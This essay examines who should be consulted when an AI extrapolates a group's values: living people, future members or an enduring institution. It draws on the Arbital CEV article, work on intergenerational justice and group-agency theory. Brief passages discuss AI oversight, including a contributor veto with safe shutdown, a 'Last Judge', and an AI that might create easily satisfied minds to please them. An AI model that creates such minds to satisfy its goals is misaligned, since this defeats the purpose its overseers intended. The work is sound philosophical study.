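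Young children, uncontacted tribes and people in cryonic storage will not object to being left out any more than the dead will, but Arbital includes them in the base. Ignoring powerless living people seems nastier than ignoring powerless dead ones. Members of these groups will also live in the future the AI shapes, their relatives might take offence, and leaving them out would complicate the rule for who is included. The strongest of these reasons is that they will live in that future, and it applies equally to a child who will be born next year.

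An infant in the base has much less of an independent voice than the phrase "everyone alive" suggests, and differs less from a child not yet conceived. Yudkowsky notes that parents plan for their six-month-old to become an adult, but the infant has no such plan. Extrapolating the infant's mind alone might produce a very clever infant, so he expected other people's wishes to supply the ordinary course of growing up.

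### Why not consult only the contributors?

The people who build and pay for the AI could use Arbital's reasoning to justify consulting only themselves. They could argue that their own extrapolated wishes will include the rest of humanity if that is right, and that they will have avoided a mistake if it isn't. They could also argue that the rest of humanity's extrapolated wishes might contain something horrible. The article admits that both arguments apply to this smaller group too.

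The argument from later admission applies to any starting set, even a single person, so it can't be used to choose one. It can only reassure people who already have grounds to trust a particular starting set, because it depends on the first members recognising whom they ought to admit. Living humanity may deserve that trust more than a company's staff does, but that claim needs separate support.

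Arbital's argument for this boundary is political. Living people outside the project can withdraw their support or get angry at anyone who seems to be taking over the world, while mammals, the dead and distant aliens can't. A builder who wants to be fair and avoid a fight therefore has a reason to consult everyone alive that doesn't extend to anyone else. This answers the objection, but it makes the present-member view depend on who can make trouble rather than on the hope that the living would judge wisely.

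The contributors may still worry about what everyone else would choose. In Arbital's example, Fred pays for the project, Grace works on it and Evelyn has decided not to oppose it. Suppose that 90% of humanity would be happy to own artificial people as slaves, even after their values were extrapolated correctly. Then the usual reasons for sharing control no longer hold. Fairness to the 90% competes with fairness to the slaves. By assumption, the 90% did nothing to help the project, so the builders would not betray any supporters by excluding them. A rule that gives weight to strong minority feeling won't stop the majority if its members care intensely about being masters.

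The article proposes a staged check for this case:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone alive.
2. It extrapolates the contributors, weighted by their contributions, and lets them approve or reject the first result without amending it. If they approve, the AI carries it out.
3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out those parts of each person's decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if they had unchecked power.
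4. The contributors approve or reject the new result. If they reject this one as well, the AI shuts down safely and people think again.

The contributors have to judge whether a result is too horrible to allow, and the AI removes from their reasoning any thought that the next stage might suit them better. It also removes any worry about the contributors' veto from everyone else's reasoning, so that the veto doesn't influence the result in advance. The filter in the third step is meant to preempt complaints, since a person who thinks it acceptable to act without regard for others can hardly object when others treat them the same way.

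This gives the contributors far less power than a base of their own would. They can bring about only three outcomes: the first result, the filtered result or a shutdown. In 2004, Yudkowsky allowed programmers about as much influence. He thought they might have three tries at a starting procedure, which he put at 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3). But someone still has to decide who contributed. Fred and Grace clearly did, while Evelyn only stood aside. Arbital suggests weighing what people did, what one could reasonably have expected of them, and how much they did of what they could have done. These criteria leave a lot of room for disagreement.

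If the contributors can veto a horrible result, there is also less reason to start with only the people alive now. Designers could begin with a base that includes animals or future generations, and fall back on living people only if something went wrong. Arbital raises this possibility for animals and again answers that animals do not sponsor, permit or threaten the project.

### When a majority excludes the rest

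Slavery in this example requires a majority that is selfish and has no wish to be better. Yudkowsky imagined such a majority, 80% of people, rewriting CEV to exclude the 20% who care about fairness. The 80% might also make sure that the 20% grew up selfish, or adopt a rule letting people do whatever they like with their own computing power, including creating innocent conscious beings and torturing them. The rule would pass because the 80% would lose nothing by it. Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that most people lack any wish to be better, though he called his own evidence for this worthless.

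Yudkowsky opposed forbidding the exclusion from the start because he thought a designer who wrote a bill of rights into the procedure would be deciding for humanity. Extra rules would also add complexity and new ways to fail, and he expected at least three of any ten rights he wrote down to be wrong. He would let the programmers refuse to start the AI, or appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the outcome and answer yes or no, but he would not let them adjust the outcome to their taste. He still guessed that whatever humanity chose next would include a bill of rights.

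Whether this restraint is wise depends on how easily a group can undo each kind of mistake. On a simple count of votes, adding people later is much easier than removing them. If the club of 100 wrongly turns away the 50 volunteers who want to join, it can admit them as soon as 51 members favour doing so. If it wrongly lets them in and they all vote to stay, removing them takes 76 votes out of 150, all from the original members.

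Under some rules, wrongly including even a very small group can do great harm. In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding an example in one scheme for combining people's wishes. In that scheme, delegates bargain, and if they fail to agree, a lottery makes one person dictator. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, that everybody else would create heaven, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. The lottery's expected value to an ordinary person is then 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. That is slightly worse than nothing, so the 99% would give up everything to avoid the lottery. But the 1% in this example are living humans, so the problem lies in the bargaining rule and also arises when only present members are consulted.

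Wrongful exclusion has a different drawback, because the people who must correct it are the ones who committed it. Under majority voting, the 20% in Yudkowsky's example could have blocked their exclusion with support from a little over 30% of the original group. Once excluded, they have no vote and would need support from more than 40%. Real outsiders can at least campaign to be included. In 1959, Swiss men voted by about two to one against letting women vote in national elections. In 1971, after women had spent decades arguing for the change, men approved it by about two to one. People excluded from an extrapolation can't campaign this way unless the model of the insiders' reflection includes hearing from them.

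Admitting people later also does not help anyone the insiders have tortured in the meantime. Starting with a small group has an advantage if its first members would want to reconsider, but the 80% would not want to.

### Moret's objection to relying on goodwill

Moret applies this worry to every being outside the base. Moret thinks a humans-only base deserves even less trust than a base of only men or a single chief executive, because one group of humans would probably care more about other humans than humanity would care about animals or digital minds.

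Factory farming is the main evidence for doubting humanity. If men had treated everyone else as people now treat farm animals, keeping them in misery and killing nearly all of them before adulthood for a small pleasure, a proposal to extrapolate only men's values would look far more dangerous than it does now. Moret argues that humanity's actual record should lower confidence in humanity in the same way. The harm to digital minds could also be enormous, because they may be easy to copy and people might not notice their suffering.

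Moret also answers Arbital's reasons for drawing the line at living humans. Predators might have violent wishes, but their victims would also be in the base and would oppose their own suffering about as strongly as anything can. Simplicity doesn't make a line morally better, since consulting only one person would be simpler still. On fairness, Moret argues that if people had chosen the base many years ago by what then seemed socially acceptable, they would have left out many powerless humans whom everyone now expects to be included. And if membership made no difference to how the AI treated a being, nobody would have much reason to insist on keeping animals out.

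Moret's proposal to add new beings to the group consulted as they come into existence amounts to applying the present-member view repeatedly. Someone born in 2100 would have no say until then, and by then earlier members would have settled a great deal, including who exists. Moret regards this rule as protection against an AI that might otherwise create many easily satisfied minds in order to please them.

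The most obvious difficulty with so wide a base is numbers. By one estimate there are about 20 quadrillion ants, more than two million for every human, so if every creature counted equally, human wishes would barely affect the result. Designers could weight each creature by its probability of being conscious and the strength of its interests, but the result would then depend mainly on those weights, which somebody would have to choose. A strategic objection is that promising full membership to powerful minds that don't exist yet gives away any chance to bargain with them over terms.

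Moret concedes that a botched attempt to include every conscious being might end worse than one to include only humans. For example, it might create huge numbers of digital minds whose suffering the AI couldn't detect. People who want a humans-only base might also react so strongly that animals end up worse off. Moret therefore claims only that there are strong reasons for the wider base, which other reasons may outweigh.

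The argument is persuasive about animals, because the record there is so bad. It is less persuasive about future members of human groups, because living people resemble their successors and often love them. But Moret counts distance in time among the things that weaken concern, and a grandmother who loves her grandchildren might still not hand the club over to them.

### Who has to cooperate

Some defenders of the present-member base think this complaint mistakes the question, because a place in the base reflects power and the need to coordinate rather than a judgment about who matters. The 2025 online essay *Moral Alignment* argued that people should build AI to be good for all sentient beings, and its readers began to argue about CEV. One thought it unjust that only humans could be a source of values, and asked others to imagine a society in which humans made up a quarter of the thinking,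 feeling beings. Another replied that this confuses morality with game theory. In this reader's view, each person would ideally like an AI that follows their own values alone, but they accept a larger base because they need other people's cooperation to build anything. The reader added that someone who cares about animals will find that concern in their own extrapolated wishes.

This is a clear reason for treating living people as judges and others as beneficiaries. It also allows the base to grow. A footnote to the reply under *Moral Alignment* adds that powerful AI systems might belong if people were cooperating with them. But power is very unequal. A critic in the same discussion pointed out that real bargaining would give far more weight to heads of state and the staff of AI companies than to everyone else, and knew of no bargain that had ever given everyone in the world equal weight.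 The defender answered that outsiders will want to inspect the AI's instructions, which favours simple ones, and that any unequal split would set off a race in which everybody loses. Both may be right, since equal weight could be the easiest rule to agree on and still have little chance of being adopted.

A comment on Arbital's article denies that equal weight for the living is even the obvious choice. It gives each of five people a different base:

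| Person | Whose wishes should count |
|---|---|
| Alice | Every living person, equally |
| Bob | Every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate, equally |
| Carol, who is rich | People in proportion to their present influence |
| Dennis, who is old-fashioned | Every human who has ever lived, equally |
| Evelyn, who has many children | The people who would have existed in future generations |

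The commenter thinks none of these stands out enough to rule out the others. If the aim is to prevent conflict, it would be natural to give each person enough influence to keep them from defecting. Equal weights would do nearly the opposite for almost every researcher, investor and regulator, who would lose most of their influence. The commenter compares this to a new world dictator who wants to behave decently and must choose between dividing all property equally and leaving it where it is. People could fairly object to either. Economic growth would make the choice easier for those who just want comfortable lives, but many people also have wishes for the world as a whole, and those wishes compete for the same resources. Yudkowsky doubted his reply would satisfy the commenter, and pointed to the passages on selfish majorities and on including everyone that he had added to Arbital's article.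 *CEV*, a utilitarian critique, argues more bluntly that the output will be arbitrary because the choice of minds is.

The need for cooperation is a reason to consult other people, and it rules out basing a group's values on one person's reflection. But it doesn't justify including everyone alive. Infants and uncontacted tribes have no bargaining power, so anyone who wants to include them has to appeal to fairness, and fairness may favour Bob or Evelyn. Future generations can be represented in a bargain only if someone like Evelyn is alive to insist on their interests.

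Anyone who decides to consult the living must also decide when to count them. Several people are born every second, and an extrapolation that restarted with each birth might never finish. One proposal from online discussions of CEV is to count everyone alive at a stated second of a stated day. This would also reduce the incentive for a faction to kill its opponents or keep its friends alive longer, which could improve its prospects if the AI counted whoever was alive when it started. Nobody can change the list this way once the date has passed, but announcing a future date would give a faction reason to act before then.

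Consulting only the living draws an arbitrary line, because a minute's difference in the time of birth can decide who is a judge. A more elaborate proposal would have the living first settle which kinds of beings count, whether alive, dead or merely possible, and then extrapolate the volition of that whole class. The living might choose to do this under ordinary CEV anyway. Requiring it would protect against the outcome depending on who happens to be alive, but it would also give people another rule to fight over beforehand.

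### Nations and firms

Humanity is an unusual group because everyone outside it is dead, unborn, non-human or very far away. A nation has neighbours, creditors and resident foreigners, and a firm has lenders, regulators and suppliers who can stop it from doing what it wants. If the base should contain everyone whose cooperation the group needs, many of these outsiders belong in it. A regulator can close the steelworks, but hardly anyone would say that the regulator's wishes are therefore part of what the steelworks values. When outsiders hold power, the cooperation argument describes a settlement between them and the group, which may be well worth having but isn't an extrapolation of the group's values.

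The seed argument also weakens, because the less a group raises its own successors, the less its present members can claim that later values will grow out of theirs. Each new member of humanity grows up among existing members. A firm, however, hires adults who formed their values elsewhere, and its shares may pass to buyers who had never heard of it a week earlier. Nations are a mixed case, since they gain members by both birth and immigration.

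Companies commonly set a record date before a shareholders' meeting, and whoever holds shares on that date may vote, even after selling them. This works tolerably for electing directors once a year, but it would be a strange way to find out what the firm stands for, because the list may include people who held shares for only a few hours.

Wrongful exclusion may be easier to correct in nations and firms than in CEV. Excluded residents can protest or leave, foreign governments can apply pressure, and staff can strike. These options don't guarantee a just result, but they give outsiders some protection beyond the insiders' goodwill. A nation that consulted only its present citizens would therefore take a smaller risk than an AI that consulted only living humans and then acted with overwhelming power.

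Living members can also reject an account of what they want, an advantage that doesn't depend on power or on the size of the group. Yudkowsky would not believe a politician who claimed to be following Fred's deeper wishes while Fred protested. If the club's committee concludes that its 100 members would, on reflection, sell the wood, it can explain the reasons to them and see whether they agree. The 200 people who have yet to join can't respond to the case for a lease, so anyone who claims to speak for them may go years without being contradicted.

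## The case for consulting future members

The future-member view holds that the people whose reflection defines a group's values should include those who will join later, even though they can't answer questions now. The argument combines three claims: future members will live under what the group decides, they will belong to the same group as the people who decided it, and being born or joining later is no reason to have less say.

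Living members already accept that when someone was born or joined the group doesn't change how much they count relative to other living members. A citizen born in 2000 has the same vote as one born in 1940, and someone who naturalised last week has the same vote as someone whose family has lived in the country for centuries. A defender of the present-member view can reply that all these people are citizens now, while someone born in 2060 is not. That reply settles who can vote, but it is less convincing about extrapolation, which doesn't require anyone to vote and which, in Arbital's version, already includes infants who have no opinion about anything the group does.

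Governments rely on the claim that future members belong to the group whenever they borrow. A state that issues a fifty-year bond expects people not yet born to help repay it as its citizens. If they belong enough to owe the debt, it is hard to see why their values shouldn't count. Jefferson would have answered that they don't owe it. He held that "one generation is to another as one independent nation to another", and on that view the living should neither bind their successors nor consult them. His position is consistent, but anyone who wants to pass on the debts without consulting the people who will pay them needs a further argument.

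Courts have begun to give weight to how earlier decisions affect later people. In 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that a climate law violated fundamental rights because it allowed such high emissions until 2030 that too few options remained for the years afterwards. Gosseries (2021), in *Can We Rule the Future (and Does It Matter)?*, cites the case as an example of a present decision restricting later freedom. The claimants were alive, however, so the ruling protected their own later years and gave people not yet born no say.

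Both main inclusion principles seem to extend to future people. Nuclear waste will affect people for many centuries, which brings those people under the all-affected principle. Arrhenius develops this point in a chapter of *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations*, edited by Roussos and Bowman (2021). Laws rarely have an expiry date, and American judges still apply a constitution drafted in 1787, so the all-subjected principle seems to cover later citizens too. A proxy can speak for future people, just as one can for living people who can't attend a meeting.

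The 200 people who will join the club later have a stronger claim to be consulted than outsiders who walk in its wood, because they will be members as well as being affected by the decision. But several philosophers deny that the living can affect distant future people or subject them to law. If these philosophers are right, the case for consulting future members is much weaker.

### The non-identity problem

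Each person grows from a particular egg and sperm, so a couple who conceive a month later than they otherwise would have a different child. Any large policy affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that three centuries after a community chose such a policy, nobody living in it would have been born if it had chosen differently.

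Suppose, as an example of the non-identity problem, that a nation can either use up its resources or conserve them. If it uses them up, the people who live there 300 years later have hard lives that are still worth living. If it conserves them, different people live there, and their lives are better. Nobody in the poorer nation can complain that conservation would have made her better off, because she would never have existed.

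Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* (2007), uses it to rescue the all-affected principle from an awkward argument. If political decisions affect future people, who can't take part in them, the principle asks for the impossible. Other writers had tried to escape by giving future people representatives. Tännsjö objects that their constituents could never hold such representatives to account. He denies instead that ordinary political decisions affect distant future people, and goes through everyone they might affect:

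- Necessary people will exist whichever option wins. A decision can make them better or worse off, but after a few generations a major political decision leaves hardly any of them. Any who remain probably live somewhere so isolated that the decision doesn't matter to them.
- Actual future people will exist because of the option that wins. They would not have existed under another option, so the choice has not made them worse off.
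- Merely possible people would have existed if another option had won. They never exist, so nothing happens to them.

Tännsjö argues that future people have no common interest in living without nuclear waste, though audiences repeatedly suggest to him that they do. Each of them, if her life is worth living, should be glad that earlier people disposed of the waste as they did, since she would not otherwise exist, and they cannot all share an interest that none of them has individually. He still believes that careless disposal would be wrong, because it makes the world worse even if it wrongs nobody. He thinks voters deciding about the distant future should look for the morally right answer instead of trying to add up everyone's interests, which leaves all the judging to people now alive.

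Philosophers have several replies. In *The Identity and (Legal) Rights of Future Generations* (2009), Herstein considers giving rights to future groups, future individuals or types of future people, and prefers types. A right given to the type "human being living in 2300", for example, belongs to whoever is alive then, so it doesn't matter who they turn out to be. Others redefine harm so that an action harms someone if it leaves her below a decent minimum, even if her only alternative was never to exist. In *Democracy and Future Generations* (Blog of the APA, 2025), González-Ricoy reports that most philosophers probably think the problem can be overcome, although they disagree about how.

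The appeal to types fits a base that a designer defines by a description, such as "the citizens of 2300". But a type has only the features that all its instances share. Every citizen of 2300 will need clean water, but we can't tell from the type whether they would want a monarchy. The appeal therefore gives the living a reason to care about future people's needs without giving them any values to extrapolate. A minimum standard has the same limitation, because nobody falls below it whether the wood is leased or kept open.

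Tännsjö's argument weakens the future-member view less than it seems to, because the problem concerns who is born, not who joins. Most of the people who will join a firm or a club over the next twenty years are already alive. If the club in the earlier example sells its wood, some of them will be worse off than they would have been, though the sale may also change which of them apply. For nations, Tännsjö makes an exception for children, grandchildren and perhaps one or two more generations.

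A claim to be consulted based on membership also doesn't require harm. Suppose a woman's parents had her only because of a tax break for families. She owes her existence to it, but nobody would deny her a vote on whether to keep it. If her country's values are partly those of its citizens, hers count whether or not any earlier policy could have made her life better.

### Whether the living can rule the unborn

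Beckman raises a separate challenge to the all-subjected principle by denying that one people can exercise legal power over a later one. "Only the future can enforce the law on the future," he wrote in 2013, in a passage that Gosseries quotes. Future citizens who dislike an inherited law are free to change it. If they keep it, Beckman presumes that they want it.

Gosseries supports this with a comparison between time and territory. France can make it a crime for its nationals to do something abroad, and can punish them when they come home or seize a house they own in France. This works because people cross borders and property can benefit someone who lives elsewhere. But nobody can travel forward in time to arrest an offender. Armenia could pass a law today requiring a special commemoration of the Armenian genocide in 2215, but the people who passed it could do nothing if the Armenians of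 2214 repealed it. Gosseries concludes that the living leave rules to distant generations but don't rule them. The argument doesn't cover overlapping generations, since parents and grandparents can enforce the law on young adults.

Magaña and González-Ricoy (2025) disagree, and call their alternative the Mediated Subjection View. They compare a constitution to the orders of a distant head office. If head office forbids toilet breaks outside fixed hours and a line manager enforces the ban, the staff are subject to head office even if they never meet anyone who works there. In the same way, a past generation subjects a later one to its law when three conditions hold:

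1. The past generation meant its rules to guide the behaviour of later people.
2. Later officials, such as judges, treat those rules as giving them reasons to act.
3. Those officials have the power to make others comply.

Influence over future members is not enough on its own to justify consulting them. Christopher Sholes, who introduced the QWERTY keyboard in the 1870s, still affects how people type, but he never ordered anyone to use it.

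Beckman could answer that judges are free to ignore the dead. Magaña and González-Ricoy accept this, but point out that line managers could also all refuse their orders at once, and nobody concludes that head office has no authority while they obey. Refusal is also difficult, because courts, contracts and habits grow up around old laws. One weakness in the comparison is that the dead, unlike head office, can't dismiss anyone who disobeys. But a notary who carries out a will also acts for someone who can no longer punish him.

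This is a good answer to the argument that subjection across generations is impossible. But subjection comes in degrees, so the claim to a say that it supports does too. Subjection is strong where a constitution is hard to amend and judges follow its drafters' intentions, and weak where a simple majority can change the rule. By this reasoning, future citizens have a much better claim to be consulted about a constitution than about a parking fine.

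Gosseries agrees with Beckman about enforcement but doubts that enforcement is the right test. Destroying an island keeps people off it more effectively than a law against landing there. It would be strange if the living had to consult future people before regulating the colour of their ice cream, but not before risking the survival of humanity. He accepts that future people cannot take part in present decisions, and thinks this makes some of those decisions less legitimate.

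Gosseries also considered whether the living could leave behind "intelligent time bombs" that would react to later events and enforce the old rules, but dismissed the idea as far-fetched. Magaña and González-Ricoy reply that human officials already do this. The AI in Yudkowsky's proposal might do it more literally, since it could still be carrying out the wishes of its original base after everyone in it had died.

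### Why needs are easier to predict than values

Anyone planning for 2150 can say a good deal about what people will need, whatever else those people want. *Why and How Should We Represent Future Generations in Policy Making?* by Beyleveld, Düwell and Spahn starts with the things people must have to pursue any purpose, including life, health, food, shelter, freedom of action and accurate information.

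Future members' preferences are much harder to foresee, because the society in which people grow up shapes what they want. Beyleveld and colleagues ask whether the living should preserve wilderness for people who may grow up in cities and not value it. Future people will also disagree with one another, as living people do. Beyleveld and colleagues propose protecting future people's basic rights firmly and dealing with their changeable preferences separately. González-Ricoy, in *Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term*, also notes that later preferences depend on the education earlier generations provide, and finds it easier to define what the living owe in terms of basic needs.

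This is sensible for public policy, but it makes future people beneficiaries again. The future-member view treats them as judges, so it requires finding out what they would choose. A right to clean water protects the citizens of 2150 equally well under a monarchy and a republic, so it can't show which of the two they would prefer.

A person not yet conceived has no mind to examine, so anyone extrapolating her values must first imagine her upbringing. This makes the result very uncertain, or in Yudkowsky's terms, gives it enormous spread. If a child who will join the club with the wood in thirty years visits it every week with her school, she may want it open. If she grows up beside a locked gate, she may see idle land that could earn rent. The present members decide whether the gate is locked, so they would partly create the opinions they claim to be consulting.

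Defenders of the future-member view can answer that they need only predict how many people will hold each opinion, much as an insurer predicts how many houses will burn down without knowing which. This is plausible over ten or twenty years, because most of the people concerned are already at school or at work, but a forecaster has little evidence about opinions two centuries from now. A procedure like Yudkowsky's, which gives unclear wishes less influence, would then give members in the distant future little influence even if it formally counted them as equals.

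Because future people can't object, a forecast of their values is also easy to abuse. Setälä (2024) observes in *The Politics of Non‐Existence* that a politician can claim to speak for them in defence of a living environment, a disputed set of cultural values or even a lost empire. Setälä thinks open debate among living people can expose the worst of these claims, but considers imagined conversation with future people a poor substitute for talking to real people.

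### How much weight future members would have

Suppose a forecast is good enough to use, and a nation of 50 million people has 600,000 births a year and no migration. The founders are the people alive at the start. Within 200 years, 120 million more people join, so the founders make up 50 million of the 170 million people in the base, or 29%. Future citizens outnumber the founders from the 84th year.

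Equal weight for each person follows most directly from the claim that dates don't matter. As with the club, the result depends on how far ahead the group looks. Over 1,000 years, 600 million people join and the founders' share falls to 8%, and with no time limit it falls towards zero.

A nation could instead give each generation equal weight. If it treats the founders as one generation and groups later births into 25-year generations of 15 million, there are eight future generations in 200 years. The founders then have one ninth of the weight, or 11%, and each future citizen counts more than three times as much as a founder. This disparity arises only from the grouping, because the founders span several 25-year generations, and dividing them up in the same way restores their share to 29%. The rule makes a real difference only when generations vary in size. It prevents a baby boom from outweighing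 a smaller generation, but only by giving people extra weight for having few contemporaries.

Discounting by probability of existence treats future people as less certain, without treating them as less important. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the nation dissolves or merges with another. A citizen born in year *t* then counts as 0.99ᵗ of a person, and the future citizens of the next 200 years together count as

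600,000 × (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99²⁰⁰) ≈ 51.4 million.

The founders have 49% of the weight. Extending the horizon indefinitely raises the future total to only 59.4 million, so nobody has to pick a cut-off date.

| Rule | Founders' share over 200 years | Founders' share with no time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per person | 29% | Falls towards 0 |
| Equal weight per generation, founders as one | 11% | Falls towards 0 |
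| Discounting, 1% yearly chance of dissolution | 49% | 46% |
| Discounting, 0.1% yearly chance of dissolution | 32% | 8% |

Discounting is the most defensible of these rules, because it reflects a real difference between people who exist and people who might. But its results depend heavily on the group's yearly chance of dissolution, which nobody knows. Lowering that chance from 1% to 0.1% cuts the founders' long-run share from almost half to less than a tenth. The rule also has to use the probability that some child will be born in, say, 2150, because any particular child is almost certain never to exist.

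None of these rules accounts for how much a decision matters to each person. Arrhenius examines one that does. It gives every possible future person a "guardian angel", an imaginary proxy who votes for whatever is best for her, and weights each vote by how much she has at stake. To calculate this weight, the angel must know whether existing can be better for someone than not existing.

If existing can be better for a person than never existing, then someone who would have a life worth 5 under option A and would not exist under option B has a stake of 5, and her guardian angel casts five votes for A. Write *u*ᵢ(A) for person *i*'s well-being under A, counting non-existence as zero. Each angel votes for the option that is better for its person, with weight |*u*ᵢ(A) − *u*ᵢ(B)|, so A wins exactly when the sum of everybody's well-being is greater under A than under B. Democracy by guardian angel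 therefore ranks options as total utilitarianism does, the theory that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being.

Total utilitarianism leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose option A would produce 10 billion people with excellent lives worth 80 each, and option B a trillion different people with lives barely worth living, worth 1 each. B wins by 1,000 billion votes to 800 billion. The unborn can outvote the living even when the living would lose heavily. Tännsjö, a total utilitarian, accepts the Repugnant Conclusion but thinks this kind of voting stretches the idea of representation too far. He also considers giving representatives only to the people who will actually exist, but finds that this doesn't help. If their lives are worth living, they will be content with whichever decision created them, so their representatives would approve anything.

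If existing can't be better than not existing, the angels of people who would exist under only one option have nothing at stake. That leaves the decision to the people who would exist either way, and Arrhenius observes that present people would probably "rule the world".

The answer to an abstract question about the value of existence thus determines whether the living or the unborn have control, which is a strong reason not to weight an extrapolation base by stakes. A member's values can be part of what her group values even if she has little to gain from a decision, and someone who will never exist will never be a member. Without weighting by stakes, the nation can only count people and estimate probabilities. Those probabilities may depend on the decision, which makes even this approach more complicated than it appears in the table.

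### Commissioners and imagined descendants

Governments that want to consult future people appoint living people to represent them. Israel created a commissioner for future generations in 2001, Hungary in 2008 and Wales in 2016. As González-Ricoy explains, such offices usually advise and monitor a government but cannot make law. Israel's commissioner could delay bills that might harm future generations, and parliament let the office lapse after one term. Hungary's could suspend administrative orders and take matters to the Constitutional Court, until the country downgraded the office in 2012. Two cases are not many, but they suggest that living politicians tolerate such an office only while it causes them little trouble.

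A commissioner can draw attention to needs that a government would otherwise ignore, but the office has no special evidence about what future citizens will value. The political theorist Anja Karnein worries that such representatives will pursue their own agenda. González-Ricoy describes possible safeguards, such as having a court or an international body recognise who speaks for the future, or giving the role to young people, whose interests are closer to those of the unborn. The British political theorist Andrew Dobson proposed reserving seats in parliament for representatives elected by environmental activists, but these representatives would mostly attribute the activists' own views to future citizens.

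Researchers in Japan have asked ordinary people to take the role of future members. In *Future Design*, Saijo (2019) describes proposing a "Ministry of the Future", in which some living people act as an imaginary future generation and negotiate with the rest. The town of Yahaba was the first to try it. A colleague told Saijo that the Iroquois had long considered decisions from the standpoint of the seventh generation to come.

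*Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2016) reported the first laboratory test. Students were put into groups of three, and the groups were arranged in chains, with each group standing for a generation. Each group had ten minutes to choose between two options and divide the money. The first group in a chain could take 3,600 yen (option A) or 2,700 yen (option B). Choosing A reduced both of the next group's options by 900 yen, while choosing B left them unchanged. If five groups in a row choose A, they receive 3,600, 2,700, 1,800, 900 and nothing, for a total of 9,000 yen. If all five choose B, they receive a total of 13,500 yen.

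In seven of the twelve chains, the experimenters told one member of each group to negotiate on behalf of the groups that would follow. That member's pay still came from the present group's money. Groups with such a member chose the sustainable option B 60% of the time (21 of 35), compared with 28% (7 of 25) in the five chains without one. The other two members also spoke more favourably about B when someone was arguing for future groups. The effect was clearest in groups with few members who, according to a questionnaire, tended to care about other people's payoffs.

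The difference is large, but the effective sample is smaller than the 180 students analysed. They made 60 decisions as groups, and these were not independent because each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen and inherited the consequences.

Later experiments have varied the method. Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021), in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, adapted the game for individuals, who faced 36 situations with different payoffs. People chose more sustainably after looking at the choice from the next generation's position. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* (2025) used the game in two larger studies, one with 1,393 people in artificial groups and the other with 1,781 people and groups based on Japanese and Chinese nationality. In both, people chose more sustainably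 when future members of their own group would benefit and more selfishly when outsiders would.

That finding somewhat supports the claim that people regard future members as belonging to their group, since the participants felt more responsible for them. It also suggests that a stand-in who expects the country's future citizens to be unlike its present ones may argue for them less warmly.

None of these games tests whether people can predict what their successors will value. Everyone in them knows that later players want money, so the person speaking for those players only has to care about them. Setälä distinguishes neglecting future people from misrepresenting them, and the experiments concern neglect. The theory behind the method also concerns motivation. *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax* (2026), which applies the method to climate policy, describes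 the imaginary generation as a way to activate people's capacity to feel good about putting the future first. Changing how living people feel may well improve their decisions, but the resulting reflection is still theirs.

Groups with fast turnover could test the harder skill of predicting what future members will think. The club could ask some of its members to predict how people who join over the next ten years will view the wood, seal the answers, and then ask the new members. If the members making predictions did no better than members who reported their own opinions, the club would have little reason to treat them as speaking for future members. A nation would have to wait several decades for the same result, and by then it would have made many of the decisions it wanted advice on.

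## The case for consulting the institution that endures

On the institution view, an extrapolation should start from a club's charter and past decisions, which are already written down and need no forecasting. Defenders of this view have to explain how a group can have values that are not simply its members' values, and what it would mean for an organisation, which has no brain, to know more and think longer.

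### How a group becomes an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set out the best-developed account of group agents in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) contrasts such agents with strangers on a beach who form a human chain into the water to help a child in trouble. The strangers act together, but nothing about the group determines what it would have done if there had been a life raft. A church, a company or a club has lasting purposes and procedures for deciding how to pursue them. These determine, at least roughly, what it would do in circumstances that have not arisen, and they can stay the same when its staff change.

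When we extrapolate a club's values, we can ask where its procedures would lead as well as what each member would have wanted. For the strangers on the beach, who had no shared procedures, we could ask only the second question.

Members of a group agent have to go along with what the group requires, though they need not like it. A worker who would starve without the job still helps a company to act. Members also need what Pettit calls a "voice", a way of settling the goals and beliefs that everyone will act on in the group's name. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought this could be one person's voice or the vote of the majority. A single spokesman is simple, but the group then does little more than carry out his will. A majority vote seems fairer, but it can commit the group to contradictory positions.

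### Three members and two premises

Suppose that the club's wood contains an old quarry. Under the club's rules, it must fence a hazard if the hazard is dangerous and the club is responsible for it, and not otherwise. A committee of three votes as follows:

| | Is the quarry dangerous? | Is the club responsible for it? | Must the club fence it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
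| Chloe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but the committee has accepted both premises and rejected the conclusion that follows from them. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had noticed the same pattern in courts with several judges. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) extends it to any group that gives reasons for its decisions and calls it the discursive dilemma. The committee can follow the majority on every question and risk contradicting itself, or stay consistent by overruling the majority on at least one.

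With three premises, a group can even reach a conclusion that all its members reject. In Pettit's example, three workers who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They should do so if the danger is serious, the protection is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different premise, so each premise wins by two votes to one, but all three workers vote against the sacrifice.

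In 2002, List and Pettit proved that other procedures share this fault with majority voting. No procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of judgments on such questions if it accepts any consistent views the members hold, gives every member the same influence, and settles each question only from the members' views on it, using the same method for every question.

Pettit's remedy is to treat each vote as provisional. The members vote on a question, check the result against their earlier votes, and adopt it if it fits. If it doesn't, they discuss which vote to give up. Ana, Ben and Chloe could agree to build the fence, withdraw the finding of danger or withdraw the finding of responsibility. Each option overrules the majority on one question, and the votes alone don't determine which to choose. Pettit therefore describes the group's voice as "constructed".

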